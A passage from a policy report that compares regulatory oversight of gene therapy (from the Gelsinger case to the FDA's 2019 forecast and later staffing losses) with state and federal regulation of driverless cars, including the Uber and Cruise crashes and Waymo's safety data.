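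Officials fixed the system gradually. From late 2000, researchers could not enrol anyone until the RAC had finished its review. In 2001 the NIH aligned its rules for reporting adverse events with the FDA's, setting a deadline of 15 days, or seven if the event was fatal or life-threatening, and set up a board to look for patterns across trials. Two trade associations, four companies and two patient groups opposed sending it raw data, partly because the FDA already collected them. The public database that the two agencies had planned opened in March 2004, four and a half years after Gelsinger's death. Building a good source of information therefore took much longer than creating the committee, which had taken three months.

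### Success in Paris, and the leukaemias

The first clear success came in France, outside the American system. Children with X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency, or SCID-X1, have no white blood cells that can fight infection, and without treatment they die in their first year. Doctors in Paris took bone marrow cells from children with the disease, used a retrovirus to insert a working copy of the faulty gene and returned the cells to the patients. In 2000 they reported that the children had developed working immune systems, and the NIH working group noted that the results resembled those of a transplant from a healthy donor. Nine of the 11 children treated had promising early results and could leave hospital and lead fairly normal lives.

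A retrovirus inserts its genes into the patient's chromosomes, and the doctors could not control where. If the new DNA lands beside a gene that drives cell growth, it can switch that gene on. In 2002, about three years after treatment, one of the children developed a leukaemia-like illness, and a second case followed. Four of the Paris children eventually developed leukaemia, and one died.

After the first case, the FDA stopped enrollment in the three American trials that most resembled the French one, according to a notice republished by the Third World Network. In January 2003, after the second case, it suspended all trials that used retroviruses in blood stem cells. It eased the suspension later that year, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Historical and Policy Timelines for Recombinant DNA Technology* (2014). A permanent ban would have been hard to defend for children who had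 no suitable donor and would have died without treatment.

The FDA handled this much better than it had the Pennsylvania trial. When it learned of a single illness abroad, it knew which American trials carried the same risk and had the power to stop them. It knew this from the filings it required for every trial. That requirement predated Gelsinger's death, so the reforms of 2000 and 2001 can't fully explain the improvement. Even so, the danger took years to appear, and a regulator judging the technology by its first success in 2000 would have seen no sign of it.

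### What the early start bought

Without the moratorium and the RAC, the FDA would still have regulated gene therapy, as it already did other experimental drugs. The special system added the first detailed questions for human trials, five years before the first approved attempt at treatment, and a public place to debate them. It also gave the NIH a register of trials, so officials knew whom to ask when they wanted safety data on adenoviruses in the autumn of 1999.

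It may also have protected the research from politics. The Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014) cites observers who thought special review shielded researchers from the "shifting winds of public opinion". Congress held hearings in the 1970s, in the 1980s and after Gelsinger's death, but it never passed a law restricting the field. The public resistance that saved the RAC in 1996 suggests people valued it. This is weak evidence of trust, though, because no comparable country or period lacked such a committee, and Congress may have held back simply because the laboratory research had turned out to be safe.

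The case against the system is better documented. Cline evaded it by going abroad, and most researchers in the adenovirus trials ignored its reporting rule. Overlap with the FDA produced two reporting standards and a change to the Pennsylvania trial that one reviewer did not know about. The RAC's loss of power in 1997 is a poor explanation for what went wrong in that trial, because the committee had approved it in 1995 with its authority intact. Its members did not know about the violations, most of which took place after the vote.

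These failures came mainly from weak enforcement and had little to do with starting too soon. The rules were in place years before the first approved trial, but nobody was checking whether researchers followed them. The NIH waited for reports, and the FDA did not have enough inspectors. In 1999 regulators still lacked enough authority and the staff to use it, and the long head start had done little to build either. Starting early takes little effort when it mostly means forming a committee and writing a document, but it also achieves little.

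The case also changes the calculation in the invented example, where harm began only after the first success, because Gelsinger died before the Paris team reported its results. When the experiments are themselves dangerous, oversight has to be ready for the first human trial, before there is proof that the treatment works. For gene therapy that meant 1990, or 1980 if one counts Cline's experiment.

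The extra review eventually became unnecessary for most trials. In 2013, when only about a fifth of protocols were receiving public review, the NIH asked the Institute of Medicine whether it still needed the RAC to examine individual trials. The institute concluded in *Evolution of Oversight of Emerging Clinical Research* (2014) that such review "no longer offers unique benefits except in special circumstances". It proposed keeping the review for trials that other bodies could not properly assess and that also involved, for example, a vector new to humans, an untested animal model or little-known toxic effects. The NIH adopted a version of this in 2016 and let local committees decide when to ask for a public review, according to *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*.

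The FDA had not yet licensed a gene therapy when the Institute of Medicine judged review by the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) redundant. The FDA and the local boards had learned to do the committee's work, partly from the committee itself. In 2019 the NIH ended the RAC's review of protocols altogether and made it a panel that advises on emerging biotechnologies in general. The FDA, now the only federal body reviewing each trial, expected a surge of applications and planned to hire more reviewers.

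## Gene therapy since 2017: hiring reviewers on the strength of a forecast

In January 2019, the FDA published a numerical forecast of how fast cell and gene therapy would succeed and announced that it would hire more reviewers to handle the work. Regulators seldom publish such forecasts. This one looked ahead to 2025, so its numbers can now be compared with what happened.

The first American approvals had come shortly before. In August 2017 the FDA licensed Kymriah, a leukaemia treatment in which doctors take a patient's immune cells, add a gene that makes them attack the cancer, and return them to the blood. Yescarta, a similar treatment for lymphoma, followed in October and Luxturna in December, according to RAPS (2019), a professional society for regulatory staff. Surgeons inject Luxturna into the eye to supply a working copy of a gene whose failure causes blindness. Its developer measured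 the benefit with a new test of how well patients moved about in different levels of light. FDA scientists advised on the test, according to *FDA's Efforts to Advance the Development of Biologics* by Peter Marks, who directed the FDA's Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research, which reviews gene therapies.

### Applications as a leading indicator

Anyone who wants to test an experimental medicine on people in the United States must first file an *investigational new drug application*, or IND, with the FDA. It contains the animal data, the manufacturing method and the trial plan, and the FDA has 30 days to block the trial if the risk looks too high. A gene therapy normally needs an IND before it can reach the American market, and the trials that follow usually take years, so the number of INDs should rise well before the number of approvals does. Counting INDs also takes little extra work,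 because the law already requires researchers to file them.

Forecasting approvals from investigational new drug applications (INDs) has a weakness: an IND shows only that someone wants to try a treatment. This is why the growing number of gene therapy trials in the 1990s was a misleading sign. To predict approvals from INDs, a forecaster needs to know what share of trials succeed and how long they take. In early 2019 the FDA had only a handful of approvals from which to estimate either.

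### The forecast of January 2019

FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb and Marks issued the forecast during a government shutdown. In *New FDA Policies on Developing Safe, Effective Cell and Gene Therapies*, Gottlieb and Marks (2019) reported more than 800 active investigational new drug applications (INDs) and expected more than 200 new ones a year by 2020. They also predicted 10 to 20 approvals of cell and gene therapies a year by 2025, based on the products then in development and how often such products had succeeded in trials.

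Gottlieb and Marks also believed that safer vectors, such as those made from adeno-associated virus, had brought gene therapy to a turning point. They compared it to the late 1990s, when antibody drugs took off after scientists learned to make antibodies that the human immune system would not reject.

The FDA's "eventual goal" was to add about 50 clinical reviewers, which BioCentury's *FDA promising carrots and sticks for gene, cell therapy developers* (2019) described as an increase of about 50%. The forecast included dates for the work, but the article noted that the agency had given no time frame for adding the reviewers.

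Gottlieb and Marks also planned to make more use of accelerated approval, in which the FDA licenses a drug on early evidence and can require further studies afterwards. They argued that no trial of reasonable size could establish how long a gene therapy keeps working or whether it causes rare side effects, and the Paris leukaemias support that argument.

### Applications beat the forecast, approvals missed it

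In December 2021 Wilson Bryan, who ran the FDA office that reviewed these products, said it had received 354 investigational new drug applications (INDs) in 2020 and 275 so far in 2021. He called the projection of 200 "a bit of an underestimate", according to RAPS's *Gene therapy developers can expect less hand-holding from OTAT* (2021). Pink Sheet's *FDA signals willingness to grant regulatory flexibility for cell and gene therapy* (2019) reports that an FDA official expected more than 500 applications in 2019, up from 187 in 2014, but this count included applications to test devices.

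Bryan may have been too hard on the forecast. Marks had described the 800 active INDs as gene therapies, and if the projection of 200 also left out other cell therapies, then 354 is the wrong number to compare it with. Gene therapy INDs alone rose from 67 in 2016 to 161 in 2019. Active gene therapy INDs rose from about 800 to 1,201 in three years, and cell therapies accounted for another 1,142. Whether or not other cell therapies are counted, the FDA was right that applications would keep growing. Growth then slowed, and Cell & Gene (2025), a trade publication, put the combined total for 2023 and 2024 at a little over 2,500, about 7% more than in late 2021.

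Approvals are harder to score, because officials count them in different ways. The table below uses FDA's list of licensed products, *Approved Cellular and Gene Therapy Products*, excluding cord blood. It counts each product once, in the year of its first licence. The gene therapy dates up to 2024 come from the slides in Marks (2025), *Updates on the FDA's Efforts to Accelerate Advances*, and most of the later ones come from FDA's yearly lists.

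| Year | New cell and gene therapies | Of which gene therapies |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 | 1 |
| 2020 | 1 | 1 |
| 2021 | 4 | 2 |
| 2022 | 5 | 5 |
| 2023 | 7 | 5 |
| 2024 | 8 | 5 |
| 2025 | 5 | 5 |
| 2026, to late September | 6 | 5 |

The FDA approved five products in 2025, half the lowest number it had forecast. Its best year was 2024, and early in 2025 Cell & Gene still described the agency as "poised" to meet the forecast. The number of gene therapies did not rise between 2022 and 2025.

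Other counting rules give different totals, but no reasonable one brings 2025 into the forecast range. The biologics center counted 10 cell and gene therapy approvals for rare diseases in 2024, according to AABB's *CBER Director's Report Highlights Advances in Cellular and Gene Therapy, Transfusion Medicine* (2025), which would put 2024 inside the range a year early. New uses of existing products may explain the difference. Marks's slides, for example, give two dates for Casgevy, a gene-editing treatment for blood disorders. The 2025 count rises to six if it includes a nerve graft that the FDA licensed that December but left off its cell and gene therapy list. It falls to four if it excludes Itvisma, a version for older patients of Zolgensma, the spinal muscular atrophy treatment licensed in 2019. The sixth approval of 2026 came on September 17, when FDA (2026) announced Fayuvi, the first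 treatment for Sanfilippo syndrome type A, a rare inherited childhood disease.

Applications met the forecast but approvals didn't, so the forecast must have been wrong about the share of trials that lead to a licence or the time they take. With 800 active INDs, 10 to 20 approvals a year means that between one in 80 and one in 40 leads to a licence each year. Five approvals is one in 160, or even fewer if we count the INDs that arrived after the forecast.

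Bryan's remarks in 2021 suggest some causes. He said manufacturing was "holding up approvals". Developers need a laboratory test of potency to show that every batch works equally well, and many had left this too late. The pandemic had also closed laboratories and delayed the production of vectors. The size of trials was not the problem, since Luxturna and Zolgensma had each won approval on pivotal trials with fewer than 50 people. Some INDs were so poor that his staff could hardly discuss them with the people who had filed them. Another cause was that, as Gottlieb and Marks noted in 2019, academic researchers often lacked the scale to run a trial that could support a licence. Their INDs add to the count but may never lead to a product.

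The number of approvals is also a poor guide to how many patients benefit. The FDA did not try to forecast patient numbers, but PharmTech's *Cell and gene therapies gain streamlined FDA oversight* describes an MIT project that predicted 40 to 60 important treatments by 2030 for about 50,000 patients. Most approved gene therapies are for rare disorders, and approval does not guarantee that anyone will use the product. Pfizer stopped selling Beqvez, its treatment for haemophilia B, less than a year after its approval in 2024 because patients and doctors showed little interest, though the product is still on the FDA's list.

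### Hiring to match

The FDA had too few reviewers even though it approved five gene therapies rather than the 10 to 20 it had expected. A reviewer's work on a gene therapy starts years before the company applies for a licence, with a meeting before the IND, the IND itself and further meetings as the trials proceed. The number of INDs was therefore a fairly direct measure of the workload, though an imperfect predictor of approvals.

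Almost three years after the forecast, Bryan's office had about 300 employees and 40 vacancies, and he described it as "sort of swamped". Gene therapy INDs had more than doubled between 2016 and 2019, and he acknowledged that the staff had not. The main obstacle to hiring was pay, because the companies whose products the office reviewed were hiring the same people for more money. He warned developers to expect less individual attention.

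Drug companies paid for much of the expansion. Under a law that Congress renews every five years, they pay fees to the FDA, which in return commits to review deadlines and hiring. The agreement that began in October 2022 specifically provided for more cell and gene therapy reviewers, according to Regulatory Focus' *Top FDA officials discuss PDUFA hiring, rapid communication and international collaboration efforts*. In March 2023 the FDA reorganised Bryan's office as the Office of Therapeutic Products. Its director, Nicole Verdun (2024), explained in *Innovative Therapeutics* that the change was meant to increase review capacity and leave room for growth. Three of the office's six divisions review manufacturing, the problem Bryan had singled out.

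Recruiting was difficult. Pink Sheet's *New Name, Old Problems* reported that the office still needed more people for its workload, and Citeline's *US FDA Gene Therapy Staff-Up* reported that hiring was "a bit short" of its goals. Bryan retired, and other senior staff left while the office was recruiting. Marks remained optimistic, suggesting in Citeline's *US FDA Cell/Gene Therapy Office 'Aggressively Recruiting' Amid Reorg, Senior Staff Departures* that a larger staff could reduce the number of trials the FDA had to put on hold.

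The FDA had long-standing legal authority, received the data automatically, could draw on industry fees and had published its own warning. It still took more than four years to set up the new office, which then struggled to fill its posts. A new agency without those advantages would probably need longer than the three years in the invented example.

It is hard to tell how much the extra capacity achieved. AABB, an association for transfusion medicine and biotherapies, reported that the approval rate had doubled after the reorganisation, but by the table's counting rule, approvals rose from five in 2022 to seven and then eight. Most of the products licensed in those years had entered trials long before, so some of the increase would have happened anyway.

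### Losing the experts

Under the forecast, the FDA had until 2025 to prepare, but that year it began to lose the people who had done the preparing. Marks resigned in March under pressure from the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. In April the health department cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA. The department promised to spare reviewers, but many of the support staff they depended on left. In June the FDA put Verdun on leave.

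The turnover continued in 2026. Commissioner Marty Makary resigned, as did Vinay Prasad, who had succeeded Marks. At the end of June, Vijay Kumar, the acting head of the Office of Therapeutic Products, decided to step down too. *Top FDA gene and cell therapy regulator to step down* (Gardner, 2026) called the office "a battleground for debates on FDA flexibility". Karim Mikhail, then acting director of the biologics center, took over Kumar's job as well. In September, after almost two years of turnover at the top, the FDA made Mikhail the center's permanent director (Jensen, 2026, *FDA gains 'continuity' as Mikhail, Davis named permanent CBER, CDER leaders*). On December 1 the agency still had no permanent commissioner, and some analysts expected this to last for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*).

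The changes also harmed developers. ARM (2026), the industry's trade association, told Congress in May that several companies had agreed their development plans with the FDA and now faced decisions that set them back by at least several years. ARM has an interest in lenient review, and in some cases the new officials may have been right to ask for better evidence. But a company planning a ten-year programme relies on FDA staff knowing what the agency agreed to, and much of that knowledge is lost when senior reviewers leave.

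### One baby and a new rule

In February 2025 doctors in Philadelphia gave a six-month-old boy, KJ Muldoon, a gene-editing drug made for him alone. KJ was born without a working version of the liver enzyme CPS1, so ammonia built up in his blood, as it did in Jesse Gelsinger's. Tiny fat particles carried the editor to his liver, where it corrected a single wrong letter in his DNA. The team designed, tested and made the drug in about six months. After three doses KJ could eat more protein and needed less medicine.

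Such a drug could not be licensed in the ordinary way, which requires evidence from a group of patients, because hardly anyone else has KJ's mutation. In November 2025 Makary and Prasad announced the "plausible mechanism" route and used KJ's treatment as their example. The route is for diseases that affect very few people, and the FDA considers the biology of the disease and how the therapy acts on it, according to BioSpace's *FDA Carves Out Manufacturing Exemptions for CGTs To Accelerate Development* (2026). The disease must be caused by a specific, known abnormality, and the therapy must act on that abnormality. Doctors must know how the disease normally progresses, so that they can recognise an improvement. There must be evidence that the edit reached its target and that the patient got better. A manufacturer that succeeds with several patients in a row, each with a different custom-made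 drug, can seek a licence, and must keep collecting data afterwards.

The FDA wrote this policy within nine months of KJ's first dose, while the Office of Therapeutic Products had taken four years. A policy needs far fewer people than an office, and much of the thinking had been done before KJ's recovery gave the agency a reason to go further. In January 2025, a month before KJ's treatment, Marks's slides described gene editing as the model case of a platform, a method that stays the same while one component changes. Changing the guide molecule, which directs the editor to a particular place in the DNA, makes a new product, but some of the first product's safety and manufacturing data can support it. A provision in Congress's spending law for 2023 already let companies reuse data in this way.

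FDA has since extended the idea, publishing draft guidance in 2026 on using prior knowledge to develop gene-editing products (FDA, *What's New for Biologics*). In October, Jensen (2026) reported in *FDA unveils guidance for 'plug and play' gene therapies* on a proposal for approving therapies that treat different groups of patients with the same disease. FDA says it also relaxed its manufacturing requirements in January, citing "explosive growth" in submissions.

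KJ is one patient, and nobody can know exactly how he would have fared without the drug. His doctors had followed him for only nine months when the FDA announced the route. The first leukaemia in the Paris trial took about three years to appear, and an edit in the wrong place might also take years to cause harm. Makary and Prasad could reply that no controlled trial is possible for a mutation that only one child has, and that children like KJ may die while they wait. That is a good reason to treat the child, but without a controlled trial, the data collected afterwards become the main safeguard for later patients, and gene therapy researchers have failed to report such data before.

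## Autonomous vehicles: permits first, safety evidence later

A road test of a driverless car needs no federal clearance, unlike a gene therapy trial. States began licensing self-driving cars for tests on public roads in 2012, and the first peer-reviewed evidence that driverless cars crash less often than human drivers appeared in 2024.

### Who regulates a car that drives itself

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards, and manufacturers certify that their own cars meet them. NHTSA does not approve a model before it goes on sale, but it can investigate defects afterwards and order a recall. The states license drivers, register vehicles, write traffic laws and decide who may run a taxi service.

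This division made sense while every driver was a person. Driving software is part of the vehicle but also does the driver's job, and the federal standards did not cover how well it had to drive. A company could install it in an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals without violating those standards. The state decided whether the car could use the road.

Nevada passed the first state law on autonomous vehicles in June 2011, after lobbying by Google, which had started its self-driving project two years earlier. The state's rules required two people in the car during tests, and Google received the first licence in May 2012. California passed its own law that September and gave its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) until the start of 2015 to write the rules. In 2014, the DMV finished the rules for tests with a human driver, which required companies to report every crash that caused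 an injury or any property damage and to state each year how often the driver had taken over.

The rules for cars with nobody at the wheel took effect in April 2018, more than three years late. The delay did little harm, because the technology was late as well. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, received the first permit for driverless tests that October. A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides whether companies may carry passengers in such cars and charge fares.

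By 2019, 29 states had laws on autonomous vehicles, according to *Exploring the mechanism of crashes with automated vehicles using statistical modeling approaches*. Some required very little, such as Texas, which required no special permit and barred its cities from writing their own rules.

### The forecasts for 2020

Companies expected to need these permits soon. In 2016 Ford promised to have driverless cars in commercial service by 2021, and Lyft co-founder John Zimmer predicted that such cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. In 2018 Waymo announced plans to buy up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for about a million trips a day, and to put the first into service in 2020. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year.

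Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the public in 2020. Its cars covered about 74,000 miles there that year without a human driver (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*), roughly as far as half a dozen ordinary American drivers travel in a year. Its annual driverless mileage across all cities reached 40 million only in 2024.

Congress nearly passed a law based on the forecasts. The House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act without a recorded vote in September 2017, and a Senate committee approved a similar bill, the AV START Act, a month later. Both would have stopped states from regulating the design or performance of automated vehicles. NHTSA may exempt a manufacturer from a safety standard for up to 2,500 cars a year, and the House bill would have raised the limit in steps to 100,000. Several Democratic senators objected that the Senate bill did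 too little for safety, and it expired with that Congress at the end of 2018.

A regulator that believed the forecasts would have hired people to process exemptions for hundreds of thousands of cars without steering wheels, and might have written rules for families who owned them. Instead, the technology arrived as a taxi service in a few cities, using cars that still had steering wheels. Waymo's entire fleet was 4,488 vehicles in November 2026 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). At the $50 million a year of the invented example, an agency ready in 2020 would have spent about $200 million before the first peer-reviewed evidence of success appeared.

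However, some of that capacity would have been useful from the start. A duty to report crashes and a few engineers able to judge a company's safety plan are worth having even when only a few dozen cars are on the road.

### Tempe, March 2018

In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit California required, arguing that it didn't need one because a human sat at the wheel. The DMV revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber sent them to Arizona. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had opened the state's roads to testing by executive order in 2015, and he welcomed Uber "with open arms and wide open roads".

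On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's modified Volvos, driving itself at about 40 miles per hour, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside a crossing. They had also programmed it to wait a second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and Uber had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the software was driving. The operator had a television programme streaming on her phone.

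The NTSB listed the operator's inattention first among the causes, but it also blamed Uber's weak safety management and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing, so no official had asked Uber how it kept its operators alert or why it had recently cut the number of operators per car from two to one. Crash reports alone might not have alerted officials. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes in the previous 18 months, but in 33 of them another vehicle had hit Uber's car.

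A permit like California's might not have saved Herzberg either, since the DMV did not test software. But it would have given officials a reason to ask about operators, and having to describe its arrangements for them might have made the company think harder about them. Arizona had the authority to stop Uber's tests, as Ducey did eight days after the crash, but it lacked the information and expertise to know that it should.

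### The Standing General Order

NHTSA began collecting crash reports nationally in June 2021, three years after Herzberg's death. Its Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems and of ordinary cars whose driver assistance both steers and controls speed. The agency issued the order under its existing power to investigate defects, so it needed neither a new statute nor the usual rulemaking process. Companies had to report the most serious crashes within a day and minor ones monthly.

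NHTSA has amended the order three times. The third amendment, in force since June 2025, gives companies five days to report serious crashes and exempts many trivial ones by setting a minimum for property damage close to the one police forces use. It also removed the crash's zip code from the form, which made it harder to compare crashes with local conditions. NHTSA restored the zip code that September.

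### Cruise, October 2023

Regulators used both the order and California's permits after a crash in San Francisco. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission voted to let Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. The city's fire chief had objected that the cars got in the way of emergency crews. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV had the company halve its fleet.

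On October 2 a human driver hit a woman in the city centre and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran her over and stopped. The car's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car was designed to pull over after a side impact, so it steered towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's early reports left out the dragging. The company later said that its staff had tried to show officials the full video, but that a poor internet connection had interrupted it. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented them. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for its incomplete crash reports. That December General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, after spending more than $10 billion on them.

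California could act within weeks because Cruise operated under permits that the state could withdraw. Omitting the dragging from its crash report was an offence, so officials did not first have to settle how dangerous the software was. Even so, they were reacting to one terrible crash, when there had been other evidence about Cruise. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) combined crash reports with the mileage that companies file in California. In San Francisco, Waymo's driverless cars had 14.1 crashes per million miles, slightly fewer than human Uber drivers, who had 15.5. Cruise's had 58.6 under one of its permits and 63.9 under the other.

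Cruise's rates were imprecise because they came from only about 750,000 miles, but a gap that large deserved an explanation. Chen and Shladover published the comparison five months after the crash. The state agencies had received the mileage and could have made a similar calculation, but the commission expanded Cruise's permit without having set a crash rate that would have led it to refuse.

### Why crash reports do not measure safety

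Chen and Shladover could calculate crash rates because California collects mileage. NHTSA's order does not require companies to report it, and most publish little or none. Without mileage, a company's safety can seem to be getting worse when its crash rate is falling. Teoh and colleagues counted 16 driverless Waymo crashes serious enough to report to the police in 2023 and 47 in 2024, but the rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles because Waymo's driverless mileage rose from 9 million to 40 million.

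*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats this as a general problem. Reports collected to enforce a rule show what kinds of failures occur, but cannot show how often unless someone also counts the opportunities for failure. Designers of incident reporting for frontier AI will face the same problem.

Researchers have found other ways the crash data can mislead. General Motors and Cruise both reported each Cruise crash, so a simple count includes many of them twice. Waymo lists no operator for a driverless car, while Cruise lists a remote one. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that a search of the 2021 to 2024 reports for cars with no operator returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. Towing figures are misleading too. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes and only the other vehicle in 159, even though the automated car is usually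 the one that was hit. Jang attributes this to companies towing their cars whenever the software cannot resume driving, however slight the damage.

### Waymo's safety record

It is hard to establish that a driverless car is safe before it goes into service. RAND, an American research institute, calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. American drivers kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous would kill three people on average over 275 million miles, and would have about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of killing none.

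No company could drive that far without a permit. Waiting for proof would also have delayed any safety benefits. RAND estimated that cars only 10% safer than the average driver could prevent about 600,000 American deaths over 35 years, according to *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024). Driverless cars are an example of Gans's learning by doing, but a state could still decide how fast a fleet grew and what data the company had to hand over.

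The first peer-reviewed comparisons of driverless cars with human drivers appeared in 2024. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.1 million miles driven up to October 2023. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. A follow-up, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

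Waymo's own researchers wrote both papers, so whether they count as a first validated success depends on how strictly one reads "confirmed by someone other than its maker". The papers use public crash reports, companies face penalties for leaving crashes out, and outside referees checked the methods. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found similar results in insurance claims. The first large comparison without a Waymo author came in July 2026 from Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. The first validated success therefore dates from 2024 on a generous reading and from 2026 on a strict one.

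Teoh and colleagues started with 977 separate incidents reported to NHTSA between 2021 and 2024. They removed those that happened off public roads, with the software switched off, or without a real crash. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. That rate is 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

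According to Waymo's latest figures, its cars drove 271.3 million driverless miles in five cities up to June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Crashes causing serious injury or death were 95% lower, at about 3 against an expected 58. Injury crashes were 96% lower at intersections, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48% lower, since Waymo's cars seldom hit the car in front but cannot easily stop others from hitting them.

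The human rate in these comparisons is an estimate, and the table shows how much it depends on the method. The figures are injury crashes per million miles.

| City | Waymo's cars (Waymo) | Human drivers (Waymo) | Waymo's cars (Teoh and colleagues) | Human drivers (Teoh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.39 | 1.73 |
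| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0 | 1.42 |
| All cities studied | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.28 | 1.49 |

The two estimates for human drivers in San Francisco differ by a factor of five. Waymo adjusts its estimate upward for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that go unreported, and gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues use unadjusted police reports for an area that includes Oakland and the suburbs. They also count fewer of Waymo's own crashes, because they leave out those that few people would report. Overall, the reduction in injury crashes is just over 80% by both methods. Even if we compare the higher rate for Waymo, 0.67, with the lower rate for human drivers, 1.49, Waymo's cars had fewer than half as many injury crashes per mile.

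### Objections to the evidence

The most common complaint is that robotaxis are compared with the average driver, a benchmark that includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA (2026) called this bar far too low. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating it does not make a car safe, but consider it a legitimate baseline because it describes the driving that robotaxis replace. The insurance studies partly address the objection. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models with modern safety equipment, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

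Driverless taxis often have nobody in them, which also makes their injury figures look better. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved an empty car. Jang estimates that, across all companies, empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference between automated and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82%. This is a good reply, but the airbag figure doesn't measure how much safer a Waymo ride is for a passenger.

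There is also little evidence on deaths. Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers have about one fatal crash per 45 million miles, counting a crash once for each vehicle involved. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes in Waymo's 271 million miles, too few for a reliable comparison unless the difference were very large. Waymo does not yet publish a separate figure for fatal crashes.

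Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance. The published comparisons leave out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo's results are also weak evidence about other companies' vehicles. Abdel-Aty and Ding compared 2,100 crashes of automated and partly automated vehicles with 35,113 ordinary crashes. The automated vehicles were less likely to crash in most situations but about five times as likely at dawn and dusk. Because that sample included cars with human drivers, it doesn't contradict Waymo's record, but Waymo's record isn't evidence that those cars are safe.

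### After the success

The federal government has been loosening its rules on how autonomous cars are built. The Transportation Department has proposed dropping the requirement for brake pedals in highly automated vehicles (Law360, *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*). In July 2026 the head of NHTSA said the agency would "absolutely" consider doing the same for steering wheels (Claims Journal, *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels*, 2026). A week later, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) described work on the first federal requirements for how such cars behave on the road. NHTSA was turning to the exemptions that Congress had debated in 2017, but now it had a real fleet to study.

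The mishaps behind the new rules often did not involve crashes. In Atlanta and Austin, Waymo cars drove past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 and reported no collisions in the recall filing. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for finishing the software update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The NTSB is also investigating a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

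Later that month the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways. Three of its cars had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic. The DMV called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Within days Waymo issued two recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*), covering driving in closed lanes and failing to stay stopped for a police officer's hand signals. Waymo said nobody had been hurt in the closed lanes, and it was still working on a remedy.

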